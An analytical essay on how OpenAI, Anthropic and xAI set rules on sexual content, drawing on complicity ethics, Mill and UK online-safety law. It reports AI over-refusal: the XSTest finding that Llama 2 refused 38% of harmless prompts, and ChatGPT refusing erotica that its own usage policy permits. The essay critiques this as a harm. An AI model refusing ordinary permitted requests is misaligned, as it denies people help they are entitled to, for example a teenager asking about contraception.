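In most countries an adult may lawfully write a sexual story about two other adults, or ask a chatbot to write one. ChatGPT normally refuses such requests under a rule that its maker, OpenAI, chose and could change without asking any legislature. A handful of companies make such choices for most people who use AI, and they don't all make the same ones.

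### The rules of three companies

OpenAI publishes one set of rules for its users and another, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has separate rules for three kinds of content:

- **Prohibited** content, which a model must never produce. The only content in this category is sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real".
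- **Restricted** content, such as detailed instructions for making weapons. A model may not supply it, but may translate or summarise some of it if the user provides the text.
- **Sensitive** content, such as erotica and gore. A model may produce it only where the context makes it appropriate, for example in science, history, news or art.

OpenAI's rule against sexual content involving minors forbids much that the law allows. In the US and England, laws against child abuse imagery cover pictures, so a written story can usually break only obscenity laws, which are rarely used. OpenAI still lets its models discuss the subject without graphic detail, so a teacher can ask for sex-education material and a survivor of abuse can describe what happened to her.

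Neither users nor developers who build products on OpenAI's models can switch off the rule against erotica. Yet OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not ban lawful sexual content about adults. They forbid CSAM, the sexualisation of anyone under 18 and intimate content made without consent. Someone who asks for erotica therefore breaks none of OpenAI's rules for users, though the model should refuse. A post on OpenAI's user forum is titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No." In von Wright's terms, the usage policies give this user a weak permission to ask but no claim to the model's help. OpenAI also warns users that its rules are "no substitute" for their ethical obligations, so it does not claim that everything it permits is right.

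Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026, has only seven absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints". Most concern catastrophic acts, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill many people, and one forbids generating CSAM. For nearly everything else, Anthropic wants the model to weigh considerations such as how likely and severe a harm is, how much the model's help would add, and what the user would lose if it refused. Anthropic argues that fixed rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw, and accepts them only where the stakes are very high or good exceptions are very rare. It also tells the model to keep to the hard constraints even when it can't immediately answer an argument against them, so a clever philosophical defence of synthetic CSAM should not persuade the model to generate any.

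Anthropic's constitution has no hard constraint against adult erotica, but its usage policy of September 2025 forbids users from generating sexually explicit content or having erotic chats. The policy also forbids sexualising minors in fiction and role-play. Anthropic is thus stricter with its users than OpenAI is, although its constitution gives the model more discretion.

xAI, the maker of Grok, has the shortest rules and gives the fewest reasons. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 tells people to obey the law, avoid harming others and "be a good human". The policy forbids the sexualisation or exploitation of children and pornographic depictions of real people, but not other sexual content about adults. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow nudity of imaginary adults to the extent that R-rated films do, and should follow local law elsewhere.

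| Company | Sexual content involving minors | Lawful sexual content about adults | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Forbidden, including fiction | The model refuses outside suitable contexts, but users may ask | Users' freedom, limited by serious harm, law and reputation |
| Anthropic | Forbidden, including fiction | The usage policy forbids explicit content | Judgement copes with new cases better than rules, except where mistakes would be grave |
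| xAI | Forbidden | Allowed if it shows no real person | Compliance with the law and general good conduct |

The companies' published policies agree in prohibiting sexual content involving minors and sexual images of real people who haven't consented. xAI's policy already forbade both when the Grok scandal happened. A published prohibition does little unless the company also builds and tests safeguards, so critics of ethics washing would be right to examine those first. OpenAI concedes in its Model Spec that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

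OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company keeps its hard rules few because it expects AI to become something like basic infrastructure. The company does not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without asking the user to justify the business.

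It is hard to find a moral principle that permits this and forbids an erotic story, since tobacco kills millions of people a year. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI wants to protect itself from "legal and reputational harm", a goal it lists at the start of the Model Spec. That is a legitimate aim for a business, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to think erotica is wrong.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

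OpenAI had considered relaxing the rule since it published the first Model Spec in May 2024. In Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, a spokesperson denied any intention to generate "AI porn", but Joanne Jang, who helped write the Model Spec, said that depended on the definition of porn. She ruled out deepfakes. OpenAI later reported that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode".

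On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December, as Butts reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift*. Critics ranged from the billionaire Mark Cuban to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group against pornography, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. Altman replied that OpenAI isn't the "elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* adds that he promised to treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other adults.

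That promise addressed a serious worry. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, noted that OpenAI was already under scrutiny for ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. Families had sued the company over suicides in which they believed the chatbot had played a part.

The plan covered only text. Its launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026, according to the technology news site Parameter, and then slipped again. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely in late March after objections from staff, advisers and investors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) explains that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. OpenAI also had commercial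 motives. TechSpot connects the investors' nervousness with the Grok scandal and describes the pause as part of a turn towards business customers and away from "side quests".

The plan still had no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the old restrictions remained in place. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change about adult content.

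Altman argued that OpenAI had no authority to judge what adults may read. The reported objections concerned children getting past the age check, users becoming attached to a machine, and damage to the company, and none of them answered his argument. The worry about attachment is partly paternalistic, because the person at risk is the adult who asked for the chat. Mill's principle would stop a government from banning erotica on that ground, but it wouldn't stop a company like OpenAI from refusing to provide it.

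### Declining to help

A right to do wrong would protect a user only from interference, and a company doesn't interfere with him by refusing a request. It doesn't search his house or threaten him with prison, and he can still write the story himself, hire someone to write it or use another tool. The Seventh Circuit's ruling doesn't prevent the refusal either, because it restrains only the government.

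A company can also be guilty of **complicity**, which means taking part in a wrong that somebody else commits. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that the seriousness of complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the helper contributes, how responsible the helper is for contributing, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A hardware shop that sells a hammer to a future murderer contributes little and doesn't know what the buyer plans. A company whose computers turn a photograph of a user's classmate into a sexual image does most of the work of making it, and can tell the purpose from the request.

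Companies sometimes argue that a user they refuse will get what he wants elsewhere. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz considers the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. He holds that each airman was still accountable, because each intentionally joined in. By the same reasoning, the existence of worse tools doesn't excuse a company that makes deepfakes on request. Those tools do weaken one practical reason for refusing, because a refusal protects nobody if the user gets the same deepfake elsewhere.

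Kutz's argument depends on people taking part intentionally, and a company that offers a general tool does not usually share its customers' aims. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court similarly held, unanimously, that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their ordinary services. But an AI company does choose how its model will answer a whole class of requests. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. The model should refuse a request that could lead to catastrophic harm even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, but it may help with a request that could do only slight harm even if most senders have bad intentions.

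On this reasoning, companies have good reason to refuse synthetic CSAM without first proving that every such image is wrong. A company that supplied it would be supplying thousands of strangers, and could not tell which of them, if any, were abusing children. The evidence that viewing leads to abuse is weak, but so are the reasons for supplying the material. Companies can also do more than refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announces measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. If some men use synthetic images as a substitute for abuse, offering them treatment may reduce the danger of turning them away.

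Complicity is a poor reason for refusing to write erotica about fictional adults, because a company can only be complicit in something wrong, and people who think such stories are wrong have to show why. A company may still decline to produce them because it doesn't want to be in that business, just as a publisher may decline to print them.

A refusal can also be wrong. Suppose a company let its chatbot write love poems for straight couples but not for gay ones. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a web designer who refuses to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, and the company might claim the same protection for its chatbot's poems. Even if that claim succeeded, the company would still be treating its gay customers as inferior. So the argument that a company isn't the state shows that it may often refuse without violating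 anyone's rights, but doesn't show whether a particular refusal is right.

### When a few companies decide for everyone

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that society can practise a "social tyranny" worse than many kinds of political oppression, because people have fewer means of escaping it. One neighbour who avoids a man restricts him very little, but if every shop in town refuses to serve him, he may have to move.

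The US Supreme Court dealt with a town like that in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). A shipbuilding company owned all of Chickasaw, including the streets, and had a Jehovah's Witness arrested for handing out religious literature there. The Court held that the company had to respect freedom of speech because it was running a town. Later courts have kept the ruling narrow and refused to apply it to websites, so it gives users no legal claim against an AI company. The moral point is easier to extend, because telling people to go elsewhere becomes less convincing as a private service becomes harder to do without.

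Payment companies already have this kind of power. In July 2025, after a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout, payment companies pressed two online game shops, Steam and itch.io, over sexual content. Steam removed some games, and itch.io hid all its adult titles from search while it reviewed them. Many of these games were lawful, and no legislature had decided that people shouldn't be able to find them. The shops had little choice because they couldn't easily replace their payment companies.

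AI users have more choice at present. If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can try Grok or run a downloaded model at home. Altman's critics could therefore say that OpenAI imposes nothing on anybody. But most people use whatever tool their employer, school or phone provides, and few will install another one to finish a short story. The three companies, all American, also apply their rules to hundreds of millions of people in countries with very different ideas about sex.

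Refusing too much harms even people who would never want erotica. A model that avoids sexual subjects may fail a teenager with a question about contraception or a nurse writing a leaflet, and the company rarely hears about these failures. Paul Röttger and colleagues measured the general problem in *XSTest* (2023), using 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 model refused 38% of them outright. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, but the test shows how easily a company that worries only about harm can produce a tool that reacts to words instead of meaning.

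Both OpenAI and Anthropic now treat unnecessary refusals as a real harm. This is a weaker objection to their absolute rule about minors than to their rules about adults, because the rule about minors blocks little that anyone has good reason to want. Some serious novels do depict the abuse of children, and a writer working on one will get less help than she would like, but she can still write the book.

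### Britain's attempt to regulate lawful content

The British government tried to settle some of these questions by law. Its Online Safety Bill, introduced in March 2022, included duties about content that was "legal but harmful" to adults. Ministers would name the types of content, which were expected to include abuse, harassment and the promotion of self-harm or eating disorders. The largest platforms would have to assess the risks, state in their terms of service how they treated each type, and apply those terms consistently.

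The bill let platforms leave all of this content up, provided that they said so. Opponents predicted that companies would delete lawful posts anyway, because Ofcom could fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking their duties, and nobody would fine them for deleting too much. They also disliked letting ministers list lawful speech for companies to worry about. Kemi Badenoch, then running to lead the Conservative Party, objected to "legislating for hurt feelings".

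In November 2022 the culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, dropped the duties concerning adults. The Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, called this a backward step, arguing that dangerous content is still dangerous after someone turns 18. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires large platforms to enforce their own terms and to give adults tools to filter out certain content, such as posts that promote suicide. The Act kept the duties to protect children. Parliament also made it a crime to encourage someone to seriously harm themselves, so some content that had been legal but harmful became illegal.

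Since the original duties never came into force, nobody knows whether platforms would have deleted as much as opponents feared. But the episode shows how hard it is for a state to ask companies to act on lawful material without seeming to censor it indirectly. It also suggests that if legislators think some content is bad enough for every company to refuse, they would do better to debate a law against supplying it, as the EU did with its bans on certain AI systems. Courts can then review the law and voters know whom to blame for it, whereas a minister who merely urges companies to be responsible avoids both review and blame.

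Companies should not wait for legislation before refusing harmful requests. Von Wright's point about unforeseen acts implies that a company that discovers a new kind of harm may have to refuse related requests for months or years before any legislature acts.

### Asking the public and letting users choose

If companies must make moral choices, they could at least ask the people affected. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative of the adult population, contributed 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared the result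 with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human judges found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group, such as age and religion.

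So public rules needn't make a model worse. But the method kept the statements that people agreed on. Participants divided over whether an AI should prioritize the common good or individual liberty, so the researchers left out both statements. A company deciding about adult content can't avoid that question, which is close to the one Devlin and Mill disagreed about.

OpenAI has run consultations of its own. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions an early pilot with more than 1,000 users. Its companion article, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, notes that these early studies led to some changes but were not representative. In a later exercise, which OpenAI reported in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested questions. Researchers compared the rankings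 with the Model Spec and found that participants mostly agreed with it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that the exercise led to several changes in September 2025. Participants were also open to erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI supported in principle but postponed, and to political messages tailored to particular groups, which it rejected.

OpenAI may have been right both times. But a company that chooses which results to follow is only taking advice, and it keeps all its power. Handing over the decision would carry a different risk, because majorities can be cruel. In 1959, a representative panel of Britons would probably have told a chatbot to refuse to write love stories about two men. Consultation is most useful for finding out what a company has overlooked, and it works best when the company publishes the results and explains why it departed from them.

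Another compromise is to let each adult choose. OpenAI already lets users change many of the defaults in the Model Spec, including tone and the rule against insults, and Altman's adult mode would have added erotica. This suits content that is objectionable mainly because it offends some people. Unlike Feinberg's bus passenger, who can't escape what the others do, a user who leaves the adult setting off never sees what it produces. But the setting doesn't protect people other than the user, such as the woman shown in a deepfake or the children who might be harmed by synthetic CSAM.

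To offer a choice only to adults, a company must also know who is an adult. In August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it detects to be under 18 to a restricted version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). Any system that estimates age will treat some adults as children and some children as adults. An adult mistaken for a child is inconvenienced but can prove her age, though she may not want an AI company to keep her identity document alongside a record of her erotic chats. A child mistaken for an adult gets the material that the check was meant to block. A company that offers an adult mode should therefore measure how often its system mistakes children for adults, publish the figure, and delay the launch if it is too high.
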